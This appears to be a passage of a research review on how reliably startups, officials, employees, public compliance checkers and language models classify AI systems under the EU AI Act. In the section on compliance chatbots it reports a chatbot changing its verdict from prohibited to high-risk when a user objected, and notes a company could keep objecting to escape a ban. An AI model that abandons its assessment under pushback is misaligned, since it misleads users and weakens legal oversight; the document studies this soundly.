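Leaving out the unclear cases, 25.4% of the startups had at least one high-risk use. The Institute concludes that the Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15% does not apply to German AI startups, but the Commission estimated the share of AI applications, not startups. If each of these 142 startups had exactly one such use, only 6% of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk. The real share is probably higher, but the published figures don't rule out the Commission's range. The reviewers also didn't apply the Act's exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, which may have inflated the high-risk count.

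The Institute validated its tool by comparing the models' labels with the reviewers' final decisions:

| Reviewers' decision | Tool: high-risk | Tool: transparency duties | Tool: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The tool's labels match the reviewed labels for 501 of 559 startups, or 89.6%. None of these startups has a prohibited use, so the figure doesn't show whether the tool can recognise one. It also leaves out the 69 startups that nobody could classify. If they are included, the tool's labels match for 80% of all 628 startups.

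The tool flagged 197 startups as high-risk, and the reviewers confirmed 142 of them, or 72%. In total the reviewers changed 58 labels, moving 57 to a lower class and only one to a higher class. The tool may have been cautious enough to catch everything, but the reviewers could also see its label before they decided, and people who see "low-risk" with a plausible explanation may not look hard for a reason to disagree. The Institute reports no agreement rate between the two reviewers and says it didn't use stronger methods because the study was exploratory.

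The 89.6% is probably also somewhat too high because the Institute revised the prompt after early checks showed that the tool misclassified certain types of use. The annex doesn't mention a separate set of startups for testing the final version. Comparing models' classifications with labels that experts set independently would be a fairer test of accuracy.

The extent of human review is also unclear. The annex says both that experts reviewed every classification and that the two reviewers checked "600-plus use cases", which is about one per startup. If the smaller number is right, the reviewers did not check most of the 2,451 uses. They could then have missed a banned use that the models labelled as low-risk, if the models rated another of the startup's uses as riskier.

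### Why 69 startups stayed unclassified

The Institute attributes the 69 unclassified startups to incomplete information and unclear law, but doesn't say how many fall under each cause. The first three examples below are uses it couldn't classify. The others are borderline types that it describes elsewhere in its report.

| AI use | What the Institute couldn't determine | Source of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
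| Predicting the condition of lithium-ion batteries | Whether it performs a safety function, and where | Missing fact, then perhaps unsettled law |
| Scanning the world's news | Whether it generates text or only finds articles | Missing fact |
| Tracking people's movements on video for sports organisations and clinics | Whether it can identify people | Missing fact |
| Predicting when machines need maintenance | Whether it is used in a factory or on critical infrastructure, such as wind turbines | Missing fact |
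| Planning employees' shifts | Whether it uses expected customer numbers or employees' characteristics | Missing fact |
| Robots that use AI | Which product law applies and whether it requires an outside assessment | Legal research, and unsettled law where the rules overlap |

Asking the startup could settle most of these doubts, but the Institute relied on public information. An answer might still leave a legal question open. If the battery company confirmed that its software disconnects batteries before they overheat, a lawyer would still have to decide whether software sold separately from the battery is a "safety component", a term that Hauer and colleagues could not apply in 8 cases.

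None of the published examples clearly depends on Article 5, so they don't help estimate how often the bans themselves are unclear. The 69 startups aren't a measure of unsettled law in general either, because reviewers who disagreed about a startup discussed it and picked the "most reasonable" class. Some of the 559 classified startups may therefore be indeterminate cases despite their final label.

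### Zero prohibited startups out of 559

It is tempting to conclude from the Institute's study that prohibited practices are very rare. If a share $\pi$ of all AI startups had a prohibited use, the chance of finding none among $n$ randomly chosen startups would be $(1-\pi)^n$. The largest share that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

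$$(1-\pi_u)^{559} = 0.05, \qquad \pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/559} \approx 0.53\%$$

This is the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a medical paper on trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. A common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of cases, gives 0.54%. Counting all 2,451 uses instead of the 559 startups would lower the bound to 0.12%, but uses by the same startup aren't independent, and the reviewers may not have checked most of the uses.

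Even the 0.5% isn't a valid estimate, because the startups weren't a random sample. They had either applied to join the Institute's list of German AI startups or been nominated by partners, mainly venture capital firms and technology companies. To be accepted, they needed a convincing business model and a professional website, among other things. Companies that sell something illegal are unlikely to seek this attention or to describe their product accurately online. Hauer and colleagues give the same explanation for finding no prohibited systems in their own database. The sample also leaves out the employers, schools and police forces that use AI products, covering only the companies that develop them, although several bans depend on what the users do.

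The calculation also assumes that the Institute would have recognised every prohibited use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which explains the shortcut, warns that researchers who find zero events must ask how thoroughly they looked. If the procedure recognises only a share $s$ of the prohibited uses, the bound becomes

$$\pi_u = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/559}}{s}$$

The upper limit is 1.1% if $s$ is 50% and 5.3% if $s$ is 10%. The value of $s$ is unknown because the Institute didn't test its tool on any use known to be prohibited.

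Leaving out the 69 unclassified startups creates another problem, because they make up 11% of the sample and, based on the published figures, some of them could have a prohibited use.

The Institute also finished its study before the Digital Omnibus became law. As well as changing timelines, the Omnibus added the two bans on sexual material. The Institute had expected no material effect on its results because the Omnibus "adjusts timelines rather than the substantive classification rules". Any of the 111 generative AI startups in the sample whose products can produce realistic images of people would need a new assessment.

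People inside an organisation know more about its AI systems than its website shows, but they may have reasons to classify them leniently. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 Dutch government bodies said they were using or had used. The bodies classified most of them as minimal risk, and the Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out that this classification spares them the Act's requirements. The Court's slides about the investigation (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024) quote a body that had labelled relatively simple AI "minimal" and advanced image and text processing "limited", although how advanced a system is doesn't determine its legal tier. The body expected to reclassify some systems when it did "the actual classification".

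### Two official reviews of the same New York employers

An audit in New York suggests how much a count of violations can depend on who checks. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to choose people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one instance of non-compliance.

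The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then had staff review the same 32 companies again. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they found at least 17 potential issues. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers published the results.

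The city's staff hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the gap probably has more to do with how thorough they were than with unsettled law. But the Comptroller's staff were looking for weaknesses in the city's work, which may have led them to count doubtful cases. The city agreed to improve its reviews and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It declined to investigate all of the potential violations fully, so nobody has established how many of the 17 were real.

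The published summaries count issues, not companies, so they aren't enough to calculate kappa. If there were exactly 17 issues and all of them concerned the one company the city flagged, the two offices would agree on all 32 companies. If the 17 issues concerned 17 companies and the city flagged a different one, the offices would agree on only 14, or 44%. A list of the companies each office flagged would be enough to calculate kappa.

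Both offices were checking whether companies had met their duties, which is closer to assessing high-risk compliance than to deciding whether a ban applies. Deciding whether a ban applies is more like deciding whether Local Law 144 covers a tool. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for instance when the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. An employer who treats the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that this discretion makes it unclear how many employers use such tools. The 32 companies had all published audits, so the comparison can't show how often employers or officials misjudge coverage. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the city also seldom drew on its technology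 office when deciding whether a tool was covered.

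## Self-assessment by practitioners and public compliance checkers

In most of those studies, the people classifying AI uses had time and legal advice. Inside a company, the first person to classify an AI system is often an engineer or product manager who has never read the Act. Researchers have studied how such people use questionnaires and similar tools, but only one study measured whether they classified systems correctly, and it used eight short cases and a draft of the law.

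### A decision tree for the draft Act

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) turned the Commission's 2021 draft into a tree of 20 questions with the help of two legal experts. A user answers at most 12 of them to reach one of the draft's four risk classes, the highest of which contains the banned uses.

Sixteen people who work in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, tested the tree. Each classified four cases using only the text of the draft, then four other cases using the tree. The researchers rotated the cases so that eight people judged each case without the tree and eight with it. They called four of the cases obvious, because the draft deals with them, and took the other four from literature on hard cases. They measured accuracy only on the obvious cases.

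| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on obvious cases, legal background | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Correct answers on obvious cases, other participants | 11 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, non-obvious cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Hanif and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 65.6% without the tree to 71.9% with it. With 32 answers in each condition, that is 21 correct answers against 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice could also explain the rise, because participants always used the tree second, after working through four cases.

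The study provides little evidence about the bans. Only two of the eight cases had "prohibited" as the reference answer. One was remote biometric identification of political protesters, and the other was a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Only the protester case counted towards accuracy, and the paper gives no separate result for it.

Even some of the obvious cases are debatable. The reference answer for software that recognises patients' emotions was high-risk, but nearly half of those who used the tree chose limited risk. The 2021 draft listed emotion recognition as high-risk only for police and migration authorities, and elsewhere required users only to tell people about it. Those participants may therefore have been right, unless the software was a medical device. The description of the protester case leaves out whether the identification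 happens in real time and whether the police are doing it, and the draft's ban applied only if both were true. Several participants asked for fuller descriptions because they had to make assumptions.

The tree reduced agreement on the hard cases, where participants without legal training agreed no better than chance when they used it (an alpha of −0.03). These coefficients are very imprecise because there were only four cases, but the tree's design is a plausible explanation. Its first question is whether the system potentially causes significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values. The answer determines which branch the user follows, and for most systems it is a matter of opinion. For example, participants disagreed about whether the truck driver's alarm violates human dignity or benefits drivers and employers. Hanif and colleagues also noticed that several participants with expertise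 in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited. A tree that asked about each element of a ban separately would leave less room for opinion.

The tree's effect on speed also depended on whether participants knew the draft. The eight who didn't needed about 117 seconds per case without the tree and 75 with it. For the eight who did, the time rose from 74 seconds to 132. They could usually classify a case by intuition, and the tree made them work through steps they would have skipped.

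### Employees classifying their own systems

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), all researchers at Siemens, studied a similar tool based on the final Act. They built a web questionnaire that roughly follows the classification steps described earlier, and two legal experts checked the questions. Employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff used it to classify AI systems from their own work.

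In the study's first phase, 11 employees shared their screens while at least two members of the research team watched. The employees' systems included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions, software that controls heating and ventilation, and video analysis that detects brawls on trains. In the second phase, 67 employees used the tool alone while it logged their clicks, and then filled in a survey.

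Several of the observed employees misread the question about the bans. The tool asked whether the system was *intended* to carry out one of the practices listed in Article 5, but they considered how somebody could misuse it. The employee with the train software, for instance, might imagine an operator using it to monitor conductors' moods, and so tick the ban on emotion recognition at work. Schnitzer and colleagues report that this often led to misclassification. They attribute this to the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their outcomes, whereas Article 6 describes types of system. They don't report how many employees made the mistake or which ban each had in mind.

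This mistake makes a company too cautious, since people can imagine a prohibited use for almost any flexible tool. A lawyer would have to review many harmless systems, but the mistake would rarely cause the company to miss a banned one.

However, employees should consider more than the intended purpose. The ban on manipulation also covers unintended effects, and the two newest bans can apply to the provider of a poorly protected image generator. A questionnaire limited to the generator's intended use would clear it. The right question depends on the ban and on whether the user is the provider or the deployer.

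In the second phase, 21 of the 67 employees (31%) reported difficulty with at least one question. Nine of them named the question, from the high-risk rules, about whether the system falls under one of 20 EU product laws and needs an outside assessment under that law. Observed employees had also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". Hauer and colleagues' reviewers had trouble with "safety component" as well.

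These figures measure difficulty and confidence, not whether the classifications were correct. An employee who misunderstood a question without noticing would count among the 46 who reported no difficulty. Half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool as a self-service, but they could still have misclassified their systems. The researchers conclude that examples, definitions and access to experts support more consistent classification, but they could not measure consistency because the employees classified their own systems and the study reports no independent reference answers. A stronger design would have every employee classify the same ten systems and have lawyers classify them separately.

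The click data suggest that people who are unsure often carry on anyway. The employees rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, but only 6 of the 67 opened the expert's contact details, so at least 15 of the 21 who had difficulty finished without opening them. Some may have resolved their doubts with the definitions and examples, which employees opened most often. Others may have guessed, a risk the researchers had identified in the observed sessions.

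### Twelve public checkers

Most small companies don't have an in-house assessment tool reviewed by legal experts, but they can use a public compliance checker. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were accessible and popular, used the final text of the Act, and performed an assessment. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as model documentation. The most popular, a questionnaire by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

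The researchers wrote six scenarios, one for each main branch of the Act:

- workplace emotion recognition (prohibited)
- CV screening (high-risk)
- an online shop's chatbot (transparency duties)
- a provider of a general-purpose AI model
- an email spam filter (minimal risk)
- a model used only for research (outside the Act)

They entered all six scenarios into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. Only the first tests a ban, and it describes one of the clearest uses that Article 5 covers.

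The researchers answered the questions themselves, using fact sheets they had prepared. The 48 reports therefore show what the checkers produce for a user who knows the facts and understands the legal terms. Someone who misunderstands "safety component", as the observed employees did, would presumably get worse results. None of the 12 checkers tests whether the user's answers are complete or consistent, and one questionnaire contains a yes-or-no question with a double negative. Eight of the 12 offer no examples, although examples were among the kinds of help that employees in Schnitzer's study used most.

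Tao and colleagues don't give an accuracy rate for each scenario because they chose not to set a definitive correct answer for every report. The result can depend on detailed facts, context and exceptions. They give only individual examples of wrong answers, which suggest that the checkers have trouble distinguishing prohibited uses from high-risk ones.

Compliance checkers can differ on real-time biometric identification, which none of the six scenarios covers. In the AI Risk Navigator, a questionnaire from the German testing organisation TÜV, ticking "real-time biometric identification" gave the result "prohibited". The Act bans this only for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. A company that uses the technology for its own purposes would have to deny using it to reach the questions about high-risk systems. A questionnaire from the company trail includes both conditions in its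 question. Two companies with the same system could therefore get different answers from different questionnaires, even if they agree about the law.

The other examples come from chatbots. In one, the chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. Tao and colleagues consider the first answer wrong, so the objection improved the result. The chatbot might have changed a correct answer just as readily, but they don't report testing this. If chatbots do this, a company that wanted to avoid a ban could keep objecting until the answer changed.

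The second case involved EU AI Act Insight, a customised version of ChatGPT published by a private individual. Given the same prompt, it classified a system as prohibited when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and as high-risk when it ran on the newer GPT-5. The researchers judged GPT-5's answer correct. One answer from each model isn't enough to attribute the difference to the change of model, since a model can also give different answers to the same prompt. To explain the answer to an authority later, a company would need to record the model, the facts it entered and the whole conversation, not only the final answer.

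### Reports full of "may" and "likely"

To measure how definite the 48 reports are, Tao and colleagues counted a sentence as hedged if it contained any of 213 words and phrases that signal uncertainty or conditions. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report were hedged.

| Scenario | Average share of hedged sentences | Range across the eight questionnaires | The Commission's own checker |
|---|---|---|---|
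| Workplace emotion recognition | 67% | 33–100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 49% | 20–80% | 42% |
| Online shop's chatbot | 68% | 41–94% | 94% |
| General-purpose model | 59% | 14–100% | 61% |
| Spam filter | 73% | 41–100% | 100% |
| Research-only model | 73% | 33–100% | 100% |

The reports on the spam filter are more hedged than those on CV screening, although the spam filter should raise the least legal doubt. The Commission itself uses spam filters as an example of minimal risk, while CV screening can require a careful look at the Annex III exceptions. Much of the hedging therefore seems to be standard text that appears whatever the user enters.

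The 65% overstates how often the checkers avoid a clear answer. One checker, the AI Act Conformity Check, is by a non-profit organisation. In its report on workplace emotion recognition, one sentence begins with a definite classification, that the "system falls under the unacceptable risk category". The method still counted this sentence as hedged, like every other sentence in the report, probably because it goes on to offer two ways of changing the system, joined by "either" and "or". Some reports are also so short that one word can change the result a lot, and one questionnaire's reports average 3.3 sentences. Tao and colleagues describe the 65% figure as a screening measure and note that some hedging is appropriate because a checker can't know every fact.

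Their more useful criticism is that many reports don't separate doubt caused by missing facts from conditions that the law itself imposes. Suppose that a company enters the call centre software from the Commission's example and the result is that it "may be prohibited". This could mean at least three things:

- The checker doesn't know whether the software rates employees or callers. The company can settle this in one sentence.
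- The law attaches a condition to the answer. For instance, software that measures the stress of people operating dangerous machines is allowed only while the employer uses the data for nothing else. The condition remains even when the checker has all the facts.
- Lawyers disagree about whether the company's reason counts as "safety". More facts may not help.

Tao and colleagues discuss only the first two. They recommend that a report give its current conclusion, name the unresolved fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplies it. For the call centre, the answer would be "prohibited if it rates your employees, high-risk if it rates your callers". Where the law is unsettled, a checker would also have to present both readings, which is harder for a questionnaire that always ends in a single label.

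The reports also often fail to tell users what to do next. Four of the eight reports on workplace emotion recognition contain no directive word such as "must", "should" or "need", though a company in that position has to stop using the system. Only four of the eight questionnaires produce reports that identify the user as a provider or a deployer. This omission matters more now that the two newest bans have taken effect, because they set a different test for each role.

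The tool in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* reads the system's documentation instead of questioning the user. It doesn't read the code, so thin documentation limits what it can determine. Tao's two technical tools check documentation or test results against some of the high-risk duties, but they don't cover Article 5.

### The Commission's checker and outdated tools

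The Commission launched its own questionnaire in October 2025 to help companies determine whether they have legal obligations and what steps to take, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). The tool was still in beta in August 2026 and available only in English. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Calculator* warns that the tool's results are neither legal advice nor the Commission's official position, and recommends consulting a lawyer before relying on them.

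ZwillGen's *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) reports the law firm's test of the tool, which found that it leaves the hardest questions to the user. Users have to decide for themselves whether they are a provider or a deployer, which is what the firm's clients most often need help with. To find out whether the Act covers their system, they tick boxes that repeat the legal definition of AI, and the tester had to tick all five for the system to count as AI. A user who is unsure how much autonomy the definition requires might leave that box empty and conclude that the Act doesn't apply, in which case even a banned system would appear to be allowed.

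The explanations beside the questions mostly repeat the law, but ZwillGen found some useful examples among them. One is that collecting voice samples from the internet doesn't fall under the ban on scraping faces. The firm advises treating the checker as "a starting review, not a decision engine".

Checkers can also go out of date. In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* still used the text of June 2024, and the last change it listed was from July 2025. Unless the Institute has updated the questions since then, they don't cover the bans on sexual material that took effect on 2 December 2026. The provider of an app for undressing people in photographs could then answer every question truthfully without learning about the ban that its product most clearly breaches. The page's FAQ also gave the maximum fine for a prohibited practice as €40 million, which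 was the European Parliament's negotiating position, instead of the final Act's €35 million.

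## Language models tested against reference labels

The public checkers leave the hardest legal judgements to the user. Language models can attempt these judgements, and researchers score the models by comparing their answers with reference answers. Some models have scored highly, but the reference answers come from very different sources, including annotators, an exam committee, and the prompts that specified what kind of case another model should invent.

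Four tests concern the AI Act. AIReg-Bench (Marino and colleagues) compared models' scores with the median score of three legal annotators. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took its reference answers from a compliance checker. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) had a model write cases for each risk tier and used that tier as the reference answer. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) scored models' answers to questions about the Act against written criteria.

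Two other studies tested models that grade legal writing. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's grades for law exam answers with those of three experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's grades with those of an official Polish exam committee.

| Test | Source of the reference answers | Task | Prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|---|
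| Marino and colleagues | Median of three annotators | Score compliance with high-risk duties | Excluded |
| Li and colleagues | Answer paths of a compliance checker | Choose permitted, prohibited or not applicable | 971 of 3,000 cases |
| Davvetas and colleagues | The tier that the case writer was told to illustrate | Choose one of four risk tiers | 70 of 339 cases |
| Virgolin and colleagues | One author's criteria, reviewed by a second | Answer questions about the Act | Not a classification test |
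| Fan and colleagues | Three legal experts | Grade exam answers | None |
| Karp and colleagues | Official exam committee | Grade written judgments | None |

None of the six tests compares models with independent lawyers on Article 5. Two of them include banned uses, and those are the only two in which no lawyer labeled the cases individually.

### Ten models against the median annotator

Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same excerpts and articles as the human annotators, with very similar instructions. Unlike the annotators, the models could not look anything up. The table compares each model's scores, from 1 to 5, with the median expert label.

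| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median | Higher score than the median | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60% | 10% | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 58% | 17% | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58% | 31% | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 53% | 43% | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 47% | 20% | −0.15 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53% | 43% | +0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 42% | 23% | −0.11 |
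| o3 | 0.723 | 38% | 21% | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40% | 39% | +0.26 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44% | 54% | +0.74 |

The kappa is quadratically weighted, so a one-point miss lowers it very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than one point from the median on only 7 of the 120 excerpts.

A higher score means the model rated compliance as more likely, so models with a positive average difference were too lenient. o3 mini was too lenient on 54% of the excerpts and too strict on 2%. In triage, leniency is the more dangerous error, because a lenient model clears systems that a lawyer should review.

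Leniency is partly a difference in caution, though. GPT-4o put the excerpts in nearly the same order as the annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.842, slightly above GPT-5's 0.838, but its scores were mostly too high overall. Marino and colleagues tried to correct this by telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair". Its average difference from the annotators fell from 0.46 to 0.13, but its weighted kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and its rank correlation fell to 0.791. The harsh prompt therefore changed the order of the excerpts as well as lowering their scores. Marino and colleagues didn't test it on any other model. A company with a lenient model would probably do better to keep the neutral prompt and clear only the excerpts that score 5, since a stricter cut-off doesn't change the order.

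GPT-4o's kappa dropped further, to 0.654, without the text of the articles. Training on legal material did not make up for small size either. Saul-7B and Saul-54B, both trained this way, scored 0.183 and 0.596, below every general model in the table.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Triage often requires only separating probably compliant cases (scored 4 or 5) from the rest. Marino and colleagues measured how well the models did this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds). o3 matched the median score least often of the ten models, but its F1 of 0.903 equalled GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1, at 0.913.

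Taking a vote among several models would not necessarily cancel their mistakes. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, both lenient, agreed with each other (kappa 0.92) more than either agreed with the annotators. The five-model vote in the study of German startups has the same weakness if its models err in the same direction.

### Why 0.863 and 0.651 are not comparable

The annotators' alpha was 0.651, and the best model's kappa was 0.863. These figures don't show that the model agrees with lawyers better than lawyers agree with each other, because the alpha compares individual annotators with each other, while the kappa compares the model with the median of three annotators. The median is easier to match because it averages out some of the individual error.

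A rough model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each annotator's score is a value that all annotators share plus a random error of their own. From the alpha and the spread of the 360 scores, the shared value has a variance of about 1.42 and each annotator's error a variance of about 0.76. If the errors are normally distributed, the median of three has an error variance of only 0.34. A fourth annotator, no better or worse than the others, would then score, against the median of the first three,

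$$\kappa_w \approx 1 - \frac{0.76 + 0.34}{(1.42 + 0.76) + (1.42 + 0.34)} \approx 0.72$$

One of the original three annotators would score about 0.85 against the median, because that median includes the annotator's own score. The same person gets 0.65 against a colleague, 0.72 against a panel of others and 0.85 against a panel they sit on.

The fair comparison for a model is 0.72. Eight of the ten models exceed it, though o3 does so only slightly. This suggests that the best models predict a panel's median better than one more annotator would. It doesn't show that they know the law better, because most of the annotators were not specialists in AI regulation, and a model can match their median by making the same mistakes. The excerpts may also suit models unusually well, because a model wrote them and deliberately included most of the violations.

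### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A kappa or F1 score can't settle whether a model may stand in for a person, because nobody has established how high it would have to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a direct comparison that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, compare both the model's score and this annotator's score with the scores of the remaining annotators.
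2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model is at least as close to the others as the left-out annotator is, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the model passes, and 0.5 or more justifies using the model.

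Three annotators scored the traffic excerpt 2, 3 and 3. When the first annotator is left out, a model that scores the excerpt 3 is closer to the remaining two scores than the annotator who gave a 2. When either of the other annotators is left out, the model ties with that annotator because both gave a 3.

Marino and colleagues ran this test on 60 excerpts with three annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none. This is a much weaker result than eight models scoring above 0.72. Some of the seven may have failed only because 60 excerpts were too few to show a significant advantage. GPT-4o was at least as close as the left-out annotator on 79% of items on average, but that figure alone does not show a pass, because ties also count for the annotator.

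Fan and colleagues applied the test to models that grade law exam answers. Their benchmark contains 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, and they wanted a model to do the grading because grading thousands of long answers by hand is impractical. Two authors with doctoral-level legal training first refined the grading prompt over several rounds. The final judge combined GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 and used the lowest of their three grades. Three legal experts then independently graded 50 answers from 0 to 10.

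The experts' grades differed by 1.95 points on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. When each expert was left out in turn, the model judge's grades were closer than that expert's to the other two experts' grades on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, so the model passed against all three with no allowance for cost. If the experts' errors are random and equally large, a judge that always gave the exact value their grades scatter around would beat each expert on about 70% of answers. The model judge won on 71%, which is about as well as any judge could do under that assumption.

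The test is easier to pass when the experts disagree a lot, because the model is then compared with an expert who is often far from the others. It can also favour a model that gives middle scores. For example, the annotators rated the credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. Suppose a model rates it 3, which no annotator chose, and closeness is measured by squared distance on the scale. When the model is compared with the annotator who gave a 1, it is 2 points from each of the other two scores, while that annotator is 4 points away. When it is compared with either annotator who gave a 5, the remaining scores are 1 and 5, and the 3 is again closer overall. The model wins all three comparisons without taking a position. Fan and colleagues found that the largest gaps between models and experts were on answers about which the experts disagreed, so their judge didn't simply solve the hard cases. The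 test is fairer on yes-or-no questions about a ban, because they have no middle score.

The original test also needs the same annotators for every item, which may be why Marino and colleagues used only half of their excerpts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly samples items, replaces one human score per item with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if the test shows with statistical confidence that disagreement ($1-\alpha$) rises by no more than 10%. If this margin applies unchanged to panels of three, alpha on AIReg-Bench would have to stay above about 0.62 after the swap.

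Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none chosen to represent the AI Act. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each model, and the result depended mainly on the task. A pass on law exams is therefore weak evidence of how well a model classifies emotion recognition in call centres. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators, because the test measures only what annotators have in common. If one lawyer in four reads the safety exception broadly, a model that never does so could still pass.

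### Labels that came before the cases

The two tests that include bans use cases that a language model wrote to fit labels chosen in advance, which avoids the cost of annotators.

Li and colleagues had no court decisions on the AI Act, so they took their reference labels from a compliance checker. They listed 3,000 possible combinations of answers to its questions, each leading to a result, and GPT-4o wrote a short story to match each combination. The checker's results made 1,029 of the cases permitted, 971 prohibited and 1,000 outside the Act. They call the checker official, but its web address is that of the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, so any mistake in that questionnaire becomes an error in the benchmark's reference labels.

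With a plain prompt, the models, all from early 2025 or before, had accuracies ranging from 50% for two small models to 78% for QwQ-32B. Always guessing one category would give about 34%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 50% to 65% for the small Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 73% to 61% for DeepSeek R1.

Accuracy hides very different behaviour on the bans. Li and colleagues give details for two small models:

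| Plain prompt | Prohibited cases recognised | "Prohibited" answers that were right | Permitted cases recognised | Not-applicable cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 69% | 55% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 74% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

Mistral and Qwen both have an accuracy of 50%. Mistral missed half of the prohibited uses, and it classified almost everything it didn't label prohibited as outside the Act. Qwen found most of the prohibited uses but wrongly flagged about 19% of the other cases. In a company where 8% of uses are prohibited, only 29% of Qwen's flags would be correct at the same error rates.

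Three of the researchers checked a random sample of 30 of these cases and agreed with about 97% of the labels. They found that the stories lacked coherence and were full of abstract legal terms such as "operator" and "importer". That may be why the cases were hard for the models. A lawyer assessing a real product faces a different difficulty, because the client describes what the software does and doesn't call itself an operator.

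Davvetas and colleagues worked more directly from the Act. They gave the model gpt-oss-120b the text of Article 5 and asked for scenarios that "clearly violate" at least one ban and qualify for no exception. They used similar prompts for the other tiers and ended up with 70 prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 limited-risk and 99 minimal-risk scenarios. As a demonstration, they had a smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, look up relevant articles and classify each scenario.

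| Tier | F1 | Scenarios recognised (recall) | Answers that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 0.85 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited | 0.65 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 0.45 | 29% | 97% |

The scenarios repeat the Act's wording, which is a simpler explanation for the high F1 in the top two tiers than the one Davvetas and colleagues give, that the Act defines those tiers clearly. One prohibited scenario is a "Subconscious influence engine" that nudges shoppers to buy expensive products "without their conscious awareness". Article 5 bans techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", so a keyword search could classify this scenario.

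The labels are circular because the same text produced the case and the answer. The writing model turned Article 5 into a scenario, and the classifying model looked up Article 5 and matched the scenario to it. Consider two ways of describing the same call centre software:

- "An AI system that infers employees' emotions in the workplace for performance management."
- "A dashboard that gives each agent a daily engagement score based on the sound of their calls."

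The first description already treats engagement as an emotion. With the second, the classifier must decide whether engagement is an emotion and whether the score serves only the employee's training. Companies write descriptions like the second, sometimes deliberately.

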